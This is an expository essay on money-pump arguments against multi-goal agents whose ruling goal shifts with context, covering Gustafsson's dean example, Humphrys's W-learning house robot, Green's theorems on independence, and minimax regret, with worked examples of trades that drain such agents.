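# Money pumps against agents whose ruling goal depends on context

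## What a money pump is, and what it means for one goal to win

A money pump is a series of offers, each of which an agent accepts, that leaves the agent with something it could have kept for free, minus the fees it paid. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Money pumps can also test how an agent is built, by showing whether a trader who makes offers for profit (the adversary) can drain the agent's money.

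It is hardest to tell whether an agent can be money-pumped when it has several goals and lets one of them decide at a time. Which goal decides may depend on what is on offer, what is near, what stands out or what the agent currently needs. For example, an animal that walks past water when hungry will walk a long way for it when thirsty. Such agents choose differently at different times. They can often be money-pumped, but the reasons vary from one design to the next, and some designs are safe.

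### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson (2022) gives the standard example in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In 1955, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean has heard that the candidate would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more, and offers to swap the contracts for a $20 bribe. The candidate pays, but likes an associate professorship at $5,500 better still, since the grander title outweighs a small cut in pay, and so pays another $20 for that. The candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, and pays a third $20 to get the original contract back. The candidate is now $60 poorer, and the dean is offering the assistant professorship again.

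The candidate holds three contracts in turn, A (the full professorship), B (the assistant one) and C (the associate one). The candidate prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so these preferences form a cycle. Preferring one thing to another here means having a standing disposition to rank it higher, which normally shows in what one chooses. The size of the bribe hardly matters, because Gustafsson assumes only that whoever prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so that some fee, perhaps a tiny one, is worth paying for the swap.

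The idea of a money pump goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In their example, a Mr. S. pays a cynical department head $25 for one swap and $25 for the next, and the department head then thinks of a third. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in 1965.

The 1955 scene may not have been an argument from lost money. Before they introduce the bribes, Davidson and colleagues give a different reason for calling Mr. S. irrational. They say that a rational choice picks an alternative to which the agent prefers no other. A cycle makes that impossible, because whichever job Mr. S. takes, he would rather have one of the others. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have kept, and Piper (2014), in *The Money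 Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, also reads the bribes as an illustration of an inconsistency that would exist without them.

When context matters, one of the two arguments can fail while the other still works. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, borrows a case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would look cowardly. And he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. These preferences form a cycle, but if someone offers Maurice all three options at once, he can choose Rome and be content. Choosing Rome looks cultured, and nobody will think him a coward. His choices between pairs do not settle what he wants from the full set. So the argument that a cycle leaves no satisfactory choice fails against Maurice, but a travel agent who sold him one change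 of booking at a time could still profit from him.

The travel agent would inflict a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses this term for the result when an agent follows a strategy that is certain to turn out worse, by the agent's own standards, than another it could have followed. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says the agent's mistake is choosing a dominated strategy, one whose outcome is strictly worse than that of another available strategy. The fee can be anything the agent cares about, not just money. For an animal, it might be energy or time.

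### Why a fixed ranking is safe

Suppose an agent assigns each sure outcome, fees included, a fixed number, and accepts a swap only if the new outcome has a higher number. Any finite series of accepted swaps then ends at an outcome with a higher number than the one it started from. Since A minus $60 has a lower number than A, no such series can lead from A to A minus $60. An agent that also accepts swaps that leave the number unchanged is just as safe, because its number still never falls.

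The only reason this proof does not apply to the dean's candidate is that no such numbers exist for a cycle. They would have to satisfy u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

Expected-utility maximisation extends the fixed ranking to gambles. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products:

EU(X) = p(o₁)·u(o₁) + p(o₂)·u(o₂) + …

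The maximiser then prefers the gamble with the larger total. A certain outcome's total is its utility, so the maximiser has a fixed ranking of certain outcomes and the proof covers it.

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a separate case in which an adversary makes an endless series of offers. Each offer adds a little money, but anyone who accepts them all loses all of that money and must also make a payment. An agent with an ordinary preference for more money will lose if it judges each offer in isolation. If it looks ahead, it cannot be required to accept every offer, because accepting them all is worse than accepting none.

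The proof assumes that an agent's valuations stay fixed, and Davidson and colleagues saw that they might not. They suggest that if someone's valuation of a thing changes over time, the thing at the later time may be treated as a different alternative, which removes the apparent cycle. They also consider the objection that Mr. S. makes his three choices at different moments, so each could reflect a momentary ranking that is consistent. They answer that a preference is a disposition that lasts over a period, and that single choices are only evidence for it. If they learned that Mr. S. had changed his mind about two of the jobs halfway through, they would reconsider their verdict. Such a change would clear him of the charge of irrationality, but he would still have lost his $50, and an agent whose ruling goal shifts with context may be in the same position.

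### One goal at a time

A robot or an animal must feed, drink and avoid danger. These goals often call for incompatible movements, so something has to settle which movement the body makes. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, a Cambridge dissertation on simulated creatures, Humphrys (1997) treats this as a separate problem from pursuing any single goal well.

One family of solutions is winner-take-all selection, in which one goal at a time decides the whole action. In Humphrys's basic model, each goal has a preferred action with a number attached, and the body carries out the action with the highest number without modifying it. Different ways of setting those numbers produce very different agents. One example is a forager with two goals, finding food and hiding in its nest. Hiding always has the number 9. Finding food has 10 while the creature carries nothing and 5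 once it is carrying food. The creature therefore walks to the food, picks it up and takes it home. Neither goal contains that plan, which emerges because the winning goal changes when the creature picks up the food.

The natural alternative is to add up each option's scores on all the goals. An animal might have to choose among a meadow at (3, 0, 1), a spring at (0, 3, 1) and a riverbank at (2, 2, 1), where the numbers are scores for feeding, drinking and safety. Under winner-take-all selection, it goes to the meadow if feeding wins and to the spring if drinking wins. An animal that adds the scores gets totals of 4, 4 and 5, so it goes to the riverbank, which scores highest on neither feeding nor drinking. Humphrys calls this a compromise action, and winner-take-all selection cannot produce one unless it happens to score highest on some goal.

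Adding also gives every outcome a single number. As long as the goals' weights stay the same, the adding agent has a fixed ranking and nobody can pump it. A winner-take-all agent is nearly as well protected while one goal keeps winning, since that goal's scores serve as the ranking, but it ignores fees that lower only a losing goal's score. If feeding wins and the agent accepts swaps that leave feeding's score unchanged, an adversary can take (3, 0, 1) and hand back (3, 0, 0). An agent that accepts only swaps that raise the winning goal's score avoids this problem, and it can return to an outcome it held before only if the winner changes.

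Animals behave somewhat like this. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023), Richman, Ticea and colleagues placed hungry and thirsty mice in front of two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. The first lick after an odour cue determined which reward the mouse got. The 15 mice stayed with one reward for long bouts and then switched abruptly, rather than alternating regularly or satisfying one need completely before turning to the other. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time. Each trial delivered only one reward, so the mice could not have chosen a compromise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one goal rules for a stretch of time than that it rules regardless of the others.

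The context is whatever fixes the winning goal. It can include the agent's own needs. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that mice turn from social contact to feeding as their need for calories rises. It can also include how near an option is and whether the agent can see it. In Humphrys's analysis of a thirsty creature, the same thirst has a higher number when water is in sight, because the drink is fewer steps away. The menu, which is the set of options available at one moment (including keeping what one has), can be enough to determine which goal wins. Maurice's fear of looking like a coward decides his choice between the mountains and home, but plays no part in his choice between the mountains and Rome.

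### Looking ahead

How much an agent loses when a different goal wins depends on what the agent expects. A naive agent judges each offer as if no later offers would come, or as if its later choices would follow its present wishes. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the first habit myopic choice and reserves "naive choice" for the second. The dean can exploit both. A foresighted agent ("sophisticated" in the literature) correctly predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it even if it later prefers to depart from it.

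An agent can use foresight only if it knows what is coming. Gustafsson holds that a money-pump argument proves nothing about rationality unless the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, since an agent can lose to a better-informed trader without being irrational. But an adversary who only wants the money has no reason to reveal the offers in advance.

Suppose the candidate knows that the dean will make up to three offers at $20 each, stopping at the first refusal. The candidate can use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, then the one before it, and so on back to the present.

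| Offer | Refusing leads to | Accepting leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C, $40 paid | A, $60 paid | accept |
| Second: B for C | B, $20 paid | A, $60 paid | refuse |
| First: A for B | A, nothing paid | B, $20 paid | accept |

At the third offer the candidate would pay to get from C to A. Accepting the second offer, which is for C, would therefore leave the candidate with A and $60 poorer, which is worse than stopping at B and being $20 poorer. So the candidate would refuse the second offer, and accepting the first leads to B. The dean collects one fee, for a contract the candidate prefers to the original even after paying. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a tree of the same shape, with pennies for bribes, and the agent again stops after one trade. This series of offers fails to exploit the candidate's cyclic preferences, but other series succeed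 even against agents with foresight.

A resolute candidate could instead decide at the outset to refuse every offer and keep A without losing any money, but this means turning down B while preferring it. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this as irrational at the moment of refusal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether choosing against one's overall preference makes sense at all. A winner-take-all agent faces a more practical difficulty. If the winning goal decides the whole action, the agent can't enforce the plan without an extra mechanism that can overrule that goal.

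The candidate's preferences don't change. When the winning goal does change, a foresighted agent has to predict which goal will win later, and its present wishes are a poor guide to that. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens. He would most like to hear them unbound and then sail home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, and the worst outcome is to stay on the island for ever. A naive Ulysses sails unbound, intending to go home, and stays. A foresighted Ulysses first works out what he will choose later. He sees that once he hears the song he will want to stay, and will do so if he is unbound, so he orders the crew to tie him up. He gets home, but suffers a humiliation that he would have avoided if his wishes had stayed the same.

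### Three questions to put to each agent

1. Do the agent's choices cycle while the context stays fixed? Every new offer changes the menu, so "fixed" has to mean that needs, distances and display stay as they are while the adversary varies only the offers. An agent that cycles under these conditions is the easiest to exploit. The adversary needs no influence over it, only the right order of offers. The dean's candidate is such an agent, and so is Maurice.

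2. If the choices do not cycle, can the adversary change or predict the context? Imagine an agent that gives a loaf and a small fee for a jug of water whenever it is thirsty, and the water and a small fee for a loaf whenever it is hungry. At no single moment are its choices out of order. The adversary has to wait for the need to turn, or turn it. Neither is far-fetched, though neither is reliable. When Richman and colleagues used light to activate thirst neurons in two hungry mice, the mice became more likely to switch from food to water, but no single pulse guaranteed a switch. The spontaneous switches of mice that were both hungry and thirsty also came partly at random, which would make them hard to time.

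3. Does the agent end with less than it could have kept, or only with something different? A move from (3, 0, 1) to (2, 0, 1) is a loss, because it is worse for one goal and better for none. A move from (3, 0, 1) to (0, 3, 1) is a change that feeding and drinking would rate differently.

The third question depends on when two outcomes count as the same. Treating "home instead of the Alps" and "home instead of Rome" as separate outcomes would remove Maurice's cycle. But Levy, following Broome, points out that if every difference in context made a new outcome, no agent could ever have a cycle and the charge would be empty. Goal scores offer a usable test, which counts two outcomes as the same if they have the same score for every goal. By that standard, an agent that swaps its loaf for water and back again, without eating or drinking anything, has taken a sure loss, because it has the same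 loaf minus two fees. If it drank from the jug in between, the fees bought it a drink, so it wasn't money-pumped.

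## The goal with the highest score wins

The simplest way to pick a winning goal is to score each goal by how good its favourite option is for that goal, then follow the goal with the highest score. An agent that does this misses good opportunities, but no adversary can pump it as long as every outcome is certain. If the offers include gambles, a naive agent of this kind can lose money whatever the outcome.

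### Goals that bid for control

Humphrys tried the rule on a simulated house robot. The house is a grid of 15 by 15 squares with doors and inner walls. The robot has to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. It senses the direction of nearby dirt, people and smoke, but not their distance. At each step it moves one square or stays where it is.

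Eight goals share the robot's body, and each has its own reward. The fire goal, for instance, gets a reward when the robot puts out a fire and nothing otherwise. From these rewards each goal learns a Q-value for every action in every situation it can tell apart. The Q-value is the total reward the goal can expect if the robot takes that action now and afterwards does whatever is best for that goal. Later rewards count for less:

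Q = expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number below 1, which Humphrys set to 0.6. Suppose there is only one fire and putting it out is worth 1. If the fire is on the next square, moving onto it has a Q-value of 1. The right first move has a Q-value of 0.6 if the fire is two moves away and 0.36 if it is three moves away.

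The goals learn these numbers by trial and error, without a map. After each step, a goal shifts its estimate for the action just taken towards the sum of the reward it received and 0.6 times the best Q-value in the new situation. The value of a fire therefore spreads backwards, one move at a time, to the squares from which the robot can reach the fire.

The number attached to each goal's preferred action works as a bid for control of the body, and Humphrys compared several ways of setting it. The simplest, which he calls "Maximize the Best Happiness", is to bid the Q-value itself. He notes that researchers at the University of Rochester used effectively the same rule under the name "nearest neighbor".

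A designer can make a goal stronger or weaker by changing its reward. Doubling the reward doubles all of the goal's Q-values, so its ranking of actions stays the same but it wins more often.

### Why sure outcomes are safe

Write sᵢ(o) for the score of outcome o on goal i, and let u(o) be the outcome's best score on any goal:

u(o) = maxᵢ sᵢ(o)

Each goal bids the score of its favourite option on the menu. The winning bid is therefore the highest score that any option has on any goal. It makes no difference whether one first finds the best option for each goal and then compares the goals, or first finds the best goal for each option and then compares the options:

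maxᵢ maxₒ sᵢ(o) = maxₒ maxᵢ sᵢ(o) = maxₒ u(o)

So the agent always takes the option with the highest u. Since u depends only on the outcome, not on what else is on the menu, the agent has a fixed ranking. Its choices therefore can't cycle, and the proof for fixed rankings in the previous section applies unchanged.

The winning goal can still change from one trade to the next. An agent that holds (4, 0) will pay a small fee to swap it for (0, 5), because drinking now scores higher than feeding, and another fee to swap that for (6, 0), because feeding now scores higher than drinking. But it won't then trade back to (4, 0), so a change in the winning goal isn't enough to create a money pump.

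The agent is safe from money pumps because, as Humphrys points out, a goal promotes its action equally strongly whatever the competition. If a goal's bid for an option depended on the other options, u would no longer be fixed. The scores must also stay constant, so the proof covers only an agent whose hunger, thirst and distance from things do not change while it trades.

Ties need the same care here as when one goal always wins. An agent that accepts any swap leaving its highest score unchanged will give up (10, 9) for (10, 0). If it instead accepts only swaps that raise its highest score, it will refuse to trade (10, 0) for (10, 9), even when the trade is free. The agent can avoid both problems by comparing the second-highest scores when the highest are equal, then the third-highest, and so on. The ranking is still fixed, and an outcome that is better for one goal and worse for none always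 ranks higher.

The proof also assumes that a goal gets the score it bids. A Q-value can overstate that score, because it is calculated as if the same goal will stay in charge afterwards. Humphrys worries that a goal might win control for the sake of a reward several steps away, then lose control before reaching it.

Under the highest-score rule, this can't happen in a world without chance, provided that the goals have learned their values correctly and no reward is negative. Suppose the fire goal wins with a bid of 0.36, and its first step brings no reward yet. Its next bid will be 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. A rival that bid less than 0.36 can't now bid 0.6 or more, because the step would then have been worth at least 0.36 to the rival, and it would have bid that much. So the fire goal stays in charge until it collects a reward. This isn't guaranteed in the simulated house, where people wander in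 and fires start at random.

### What the rule wastes

The agent takes (10, 0) over (9, 9). It gains 1 for feeding and gives up 9 for drinking, because it ignores the drinking score once the feeding score is higher. By the test in the previous section, this is a change and not a loss, since the feeding score rises. An agent that added up its scores would count it as a drop from 18 to 10.

A designer might try to fix this by giving the neglected goal a larger reward. Humphrys uses two situations to show why that fails. The numbers are scores for goal 1 and goal 2.

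| Situation | Option 1 | Option 2 | The rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | option 1 |
| y | (0, 1.1) | (0.9, 1) | option 1 |

Option 2 is the sensible choice in both situations, because one goal gives up 0.1 and the other gains 0.9. To get option 2 in situation x, the designer has to multiply goal 2's scores by more than 1.22, which raises 0.9 above 1.1. But situation y requires a multiplier below 0.82, which lowers 1.1 below 0.9, so no single multiplier works in both. Humphrys expects cases like this to be typical, since a goal that benefits from a small detour on one occasion will lose slightly from one on another.

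The rule can also hand control to a goal whose reward barely depends on what the robot does. The goal of keeping out of the family's way earns its reward on every step except when the robot is in the way. With γ at 0.6, a steady reward of r per step is worth r / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5r. If r were 0.67, this goal would bid nearly 1.7 in an empty house, where almost any action would earn the reward, and would outbid a fire goal that bids 1. That is probably why Humphrys's search for good rewards gave this goal only 0.08 under the highest-score rule, but 0.67 in a version where goals bid according to how much they stood to lose.

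### A pump that needs a coin

Suppose the agent has two goals, feeding and drinking, and three prizes are available. A meal (F) scores (1, 0), a jug of water (W) scores (0, 1), and a snack (S) scores (0.6, 0). Each fee lowers every score by 0.05. The agent holds a ticket for a coin flip that gives the meal on heads and the water on tails. Each of these two prizes comes up half the time, so the ticket is worth (0.5, 0.5).

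The adversary first offers the agent the snack in exchange for the ticket and a fee. After the coin lands, the adversary offers the prize the ticket would have won in exchange for the snack and a second fee.

| Stage | Holding | Scores | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ticket | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| After the first swap | snack, one fee paid | (0.55, −0.05) | 0.55 |
| Heads, after the second swap | meal, two fees paid | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.9 |
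| Tails, after the second swap | water, two fees paid | (−0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 |

A naive agent accepts both offers, because its best score rises each time. If it had kept the ticket, it would have had the same meal or water without the fees. It loses 0.1 on every goal, whichever way the coin falls. The adversary takes no risk, because it uses the ticket to supply the prize, gets its snack back and keeps both fees.

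The agent's choices do not cycle even here, because at any given moment it ranks gambles by a single number, the highest of the goals' expected scores. But that number undervalues a gamble when different outcomes would benefit different goals. No goal has an expected score above 0.5 before the flip, though one of them is certain to have a score of 1 afterward. The adversary buys the ticket from the agent before the flip, while the agent undervalues it, and sells the prize back afterward, when the agent values it fully.

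The gap between 0.5 and 1 also limits what the adversary can take. If the snack scores s for feeding, the first fee must be less than s − 0.5 and the second less than 1 − s, so they total less than 0.5. The gap widens with more goals. If there are eight goals and a ticket gives a randomly chosen one a prize worth 1, the ticket's expected score for each goal is only 0.125, and the fees can total almost 0.875.

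If the agent knows about both offers and can predict its own choices, it refuses the first offer. It sees that it will accept the second offer whichever way the coin lands, so giving up the ticket gives an average of 0.4 for each goal, while keeping it gives 0.5.

Another remedy is for the agent to take the highest score any goal gets in each outcome and average those, instead of averaging each goal's scores and taking the highest average. The ticket would then be worth 1, since some goal gets 1 either way, and the agent would refuse the snack. It would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with u as its utility, although it would still take (10, 0) over (9, 9). Humphrys's robot can't do this with its bids alone, because each bid is already an average over possible outcomes. For example, the fire goal's Q-value for "smoke to the north" averages over close and distant fires.

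### Green's theorems

The coin-flip pump resembles an old argument in economics that anyone who departs from expected utility could be led to "make book against himself", or accept a series of bets that leaves him worse off. In *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) says that people often quoted this argument but apparently nobody had written it down, and works out when it is correct.

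Green's agents accept any gamble they like at least as much as the one they hold, without considering later offers. The key condition is independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two gambles to remain indifferent when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. The highest-score agent violates this condition. It is indifferent between the meal and the water because both have a best score of 1. But when each is mixed half and half with the meal, the meal mixture is still a certain meal, worth 1, while the water mixture is the coin flip, worth 0.5.

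Green proves that if an agent's preferences violate independence, there is some gamble it could hold that lets an outsider gain money with some probability and never lose any. In the proof, the outsider swaps part of the gamble for something the agent likes equally well on its own but prefers as part of the mixture. If chance then selects that part, the outsider swaps the original back. In this case, the outsider sells the highest-score agent a guaranteed meal in place of the ticket, then exchanges the meal for the water if the coin lands tails. The snack in the example above plays the same role as the guaranteed meal.

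So Green's theorem describes this kind of pump, but it does not strictly apply to this agent, because Green considers gambles over amounts of money, where an outcome is one number, and this agent has a separate score for each goal. The construction still carries over. It also requires the outsider to see how the coin lands. Otherwise, the outsider might hand over a meal when the ticket had yielded only water.

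Another of Green's theorems gives the agent some protection if it starts with something certain. The theorem applies to preferences under which a mixture is never better than both of its parts. The highest-score agent has such preferences because an average of scores can't exceed the larger of them. If the agent trades a sure thing for a gamble it likes better, at least one part of that gamble must be better than the sure thing. The same is true of every later swap, so at least one possible final outcome is better than what the agent started with, and the adversary can't make it worse off in every case.

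In practice, starting with something certain protects the agent very little, because the adversary can trade it the gamble first and still make it worse off on average. Suppose the agent has a certain (0.49, 0.49), and the adversary offers to swap it for the coin-flip ticket without a fee. The agent accepts, because 0.5 is more than 0.49. The adversary then runs the same pump as before, leaving the agent with an average of 0.4 for each goal. This is not a sure loss, because the agent might get a meal worth 0.9 after fees, but an adversary who traded with many such agents would profit steadily.

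An agent that adds up its expected scores satisfies independence. It values the ticket at 1 and the snack at 0.6 before fees, so it refuses the first swap.

### The house-robot comparison

Humphrys's experiments date from the mid-1990s, when a table of 10.8 million Q-values, about 40 megabytes, was becoming impractical on his computer. He scored each robot from the household's point of view. A robot earned 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt. It lost 1 point for getting in the family's way and smaller amounts for leaving fires burning or strangers unwatched. Each robot ran for 20,000 steps.

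| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner for the whole task | 6.3 |
| Hand-coded program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| Separate goals, with a learned switch between them | 13.6 |
| Highest score wins | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |
| Adding up the goals' scores | not tested |

Negotiated W-learning gives control to a goal according to how much it would lose if another goal were in control. Both this method and the highest-score rule beat the hand-coded program by a wide margin. That program ignored people while smoke was in sight and ignored dirt while people were in sight. The better robots switched between goals much more freely.

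The ranking of the two bidding rules is less certain. For each rule, Humphrys searched for the best set of rewards using a genetic algorithm with a population of 60 over 30 generations, and reported the best robot it found. He thinks this house suited the highest-score rule, because two goals that called for moves in similar directions usually had similar scores for each other's moves. Situations like (1.1, 0) against (1, 0.9) rarely arose. Humphrys called it "perhaps still an open question" which way of bidding was better.

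None of the scores measures resistance to an adversary, so a robot could score 15.3 in this house and still pay twice for the outcome of a coin flip. People crossed the rooms at random, fires spread at random, and nobody watched the robot's choices to exploit them. Humphrys describes the world as "very much a non-malicious one", by which he means that the robot's limited senses did not badly mislead its learning.

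Unfortunately, the result for adding up the scores is missing, though adding is the obvious alternative and is safe from this pump. Humphrys expected it to do badly. He imagines seven goals, one of which scores 10 for the first action and 0 for the second, while the other six each score 3 and 5. The totals are 28 and 30, so a robot that adds scores takes the second action, and the chance to score 10 may never come again. A robot that follows the highest-score rule takes the first. He also argues that adding Q-values makes a robot dither, because each Q-value is calculated as if its own goal will control the robot from then on, which can't be true of every goal.

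Later work gives some support to adding the goals' Q-values together. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) tested an agent that did this in a grid world where it had to balance several bodily needs. The agent learned faster than one with a single network for all of them, and coped better when its surroundings changed. That comparison doesn't show whether adding works better than the highest-score rule.

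Some recent designs blend the proposed actions. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), four controllers (for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring) each propose a movement, and an arbiter combines the proposals according to their priorities. Training pushes the arbiter to give most of the weight to a few controllers, which brings it closer to winner-take-all selection. Humphrys had pointed out that blending makes sense only for some kinds of action. A robot can average two speeds for its left wheel, but if one goal's action is to pass a pillar on the left and another's is to pass it on the right, averaging them steers the robot into the pillar.

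## The goal with the most to lose wins

The highest-score rule takes (10, 0) over (9, 9) because each goal bids the score of its favourite option, regardless of how well it would do under the alternative. Humphrys proposed that each goal should instead bid its stake, the amount it would lose if the agent did not take its favourite option. Between (10, 0) and (9, 9), feeding would lose 1 and drinking would lose 9, so drinking wins and the agent takes (9, 9). The rule also picks the sensible option in both situations where no single multiplier worked, because a goal with 0.9 at stake outbids one with 0.1.

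But how much a goal stands to lose depends on the other options available, so this agent has no fixed ranking of outcomes. An adversary can money-pump it even when every outcome is certain. Offers made one at a time are enough if the agent has three goals, but the adversary must make two offers at once if the agent has only two.

### How the lead passes from goal to goal

How much a goal loses depends on which option the agent takes instead, and so on which other goal wins. Humphrys settles this in rounds, in a procedure he calls Negotiated W-learning. It picks one goal at random to lead, with a bid of 0. Every other goal i then works out its stake against the leader k:

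Wᵢ = sᵢ(i's favourite) − sᵢ(k's favourite)

If the largest of these stakes is higher than the leader's bid, the goal with that stake becomes the leader and the stake becomes its bid. The agent then recalculates the other goals' stakes against the new leader. When none of these stakes is higher than the leader's bid, the agent takes the option that is best according to the leading goal.

Suppose the menu has a meal at (10, 0) and a jug of water at (0, 9), and feeding starts in the lead. Drinking would lose 9 if the agent chose the meal, so drinking takes the lead with a bid of 9. Feeding would lose 10 if the agent chose the jug, so feeding retakes the lead with a bid of 10. Drinking would still lose only 9 from the meal, so feeding wins.

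Humphrys proves that with n goals this ends within n steps. Each new leader bids more than the one before, and its bid equals the largest loss that the old leader's option causes to any goal. If the same goal lost the lead twice, the winning bid against it would be the same both times, because its favourite option causes the same losses. That is impossible because the bids always rise, so each goal can lose the lead only once, and the lead changes at most n times. Humphrys (1995) had earlier proved in *W-learning* a looser limit of n² for a version in which any goal that outbids the leader may take over, even if another goal would bid more. In practice, the house robot, with eight goals, went through an average of only 2.3 leaders per decision.

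Negotiation works only if each goal can score the other goals' favourite options, but the original form, W-learning, doesn't need this. Each goal has a bid for every situation. When another goal wins, the losing goal's loss is the value it expected from its own favourite option minus the sum of the reward it received and the value of the situation that followed. Its bid is the average of its losses in that situation. If a goal loses 2, then 4, then 3 in the same situation, its bid goes from 2 to 3 and stays there.

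A goal's bid does not change while it is winning. A winning goal loses nothing, so if it kept updating, its bid would sink towards 0 and control would keep passing from one goal to another. But one unlucky experience can make a goal's bid too high, and nothing will correct the bid once that goal is winning. Humphrys deals with this by choosing winners partly at random at first. The pumps below assume that the agent already knows the stakes, as it does when its goals negotiate. A W-learning agent would have to meet each kind of offer a few times before it responded in the same way.

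Which goal wins can depend on which one starts. Humphrys gives an example with three goals, where each column shows what one goal's favourite option would cost the others:

| | Goal 1's favourite | Goal 2's favourite | Goal 3's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to goal 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Loss to goal 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Loss to goal 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If goal 2 starts, goal 1 takes the lead with a bid of 3. The others lose nothing if goal 1 gets its favourite, so goal 1 wins. If goal 3 starts, goal 2 takes the lead with a bid of 9. Goal 1 would lose only 3, which is too little to outbid goal 2, so goal 2 wins.

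This table can result from scores of (3, 9, 0) for goal 1's favourite, (0, 9, 0) for goal 2's and (3, 0, 0) for goal 3's. When goal 3 starts, the agent therefore takes (0, 9, 0) even though (3, 9, 0) is available. It loses 3 on goal 1 and gains nothing, even without an adversary. The agent could avoid this by breaking goal 2's tie in favour of the option that is better for goal 1. But if that option were (3, 8.9, 0), there would be no tie, and the agent would give up 3 on goal 1 to gain 0.1 on goal 2.

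### Making the worst loss as small as possible

Negotiation stops at the first leader that no other goal outbids, which may not be the best one available. Another of Humphrys's examples has four goals, and each option is the favourite of the goal with the same number.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
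| Goal 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goal 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Largest loss to any goal | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If goal 4 starts, goal 3 takes over with a bid of 0.5 and wins, and no goal loses more than 0.3. If goal 1 starts, goal 2 takes over with a bid of 1. Goal 1 can match that bid but can't beat it, so the agent takes option 2 and goal 1 gets nothing.

When every goal can score every option, Humphrys recommends skipping the negotiation. The agent finds the largest loss each option would cause to any goal, and takes the option for which that loss is smallest:

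choose a to minimise maxᵢ [ maxᵦ sᵢ(b) − sᵢ(a) ]

This rule always picks option 3 in the table. It can also pick a compromise that is no goal's favourite. From a menu of (10, 0), (0, 9) and (5, 6), it picks (5, 6), where no goal loses more than 5. The second goal would lose 9 under (10, 0), and the first would lose 10 under (0, 9). The rule is therefore not strictly winner-take-all, although it still picks a goal's favourite when that goal would lose heavily under every other option.

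Decision theorists call this formula minimax regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) traces it to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. It applies when the results of a choice depend on an unknown state of the world and nobody can say how probable each state is. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) defines the regret of an act in a given state as the highest utility available from any act on the menu in that state, minus the utility of the act itself. The rule picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. If "state" is replaced with "goal", regret is the part of a goal's stake that the act leaves unmet, and the rule is the one Humphrys recommends.

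The case for the rule is much the same in both settings. Humphrys considers an alternative based on the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which would pick the option whose lowest score is highest. He objects that a goal with very low scores for everything could then control the agent, even though it had almost nothing to gain. Anderson and Zachary raise the same objection to planning for the highest possible cost. If every plan does badly in one disaster scenario, that scenario determines the decision, even if the plans hardly differ in it.

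In minimax regret, only one state of the world turns out to be real, whereas Humphrys's agent gets its scores on all its goals at once. The formula gives the same choice either way, so what economists and statisticians have proved about minimax regret also applies to the agent.

### Three goals and a cycle

When the adversary makes a single offer, the agent can only keep what it has or swap. Negotiation and the compromise rule then give the same result, whichever goal starts. The agent accepts if the largest gain to any goal is greater than the largest loss to any goal. Suppose its goals are feeding, drinking and safety, and the adversary has three outcomes to trade: A = (0, 1, 3), B = (3, 0, 1) and C = (1, 3, 0).

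| Swap | Feeding | Drinking | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| B for C | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| C for A | −1 | −2 | +3 |

In every row one goal gains 3 and no goal loses more than 2, so the agent accepts all three swaps and ends up with A again. Suppose each swap carries a fee that lowers every score by 0.1. The largest gain is then 2.9 and the largest loss 2.1, so the agent still accepts. After three swaps it holds A with every score down by 0.3, which makes the scores (−0.3, 0.7, 2.7).

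The adversary can then start again. Stakes are differences between scores, so the fees from earlier laps cancel out and the agent is equally willing to trade on every lap. The fee f only has to satisfy 3 − f > 2 + f, so any fee below 0.5 works, and each lap can lower the agent's score on every goal by almost 1.5.

This agent is as exposed as the dean's candidate, because nothing about its needs or surroundings has to change. Foresight would help it in the same way, since an agent that knew exactly these three offers were coming would stop at B after one fee. An agent that added up its scores would refuse to pay for any of the swaps, because A, B and C all total 4. In each swap, one goal gains 3 and the other two lose 3 between them, but the stake rule compares the gain only with the larger of the two losses.

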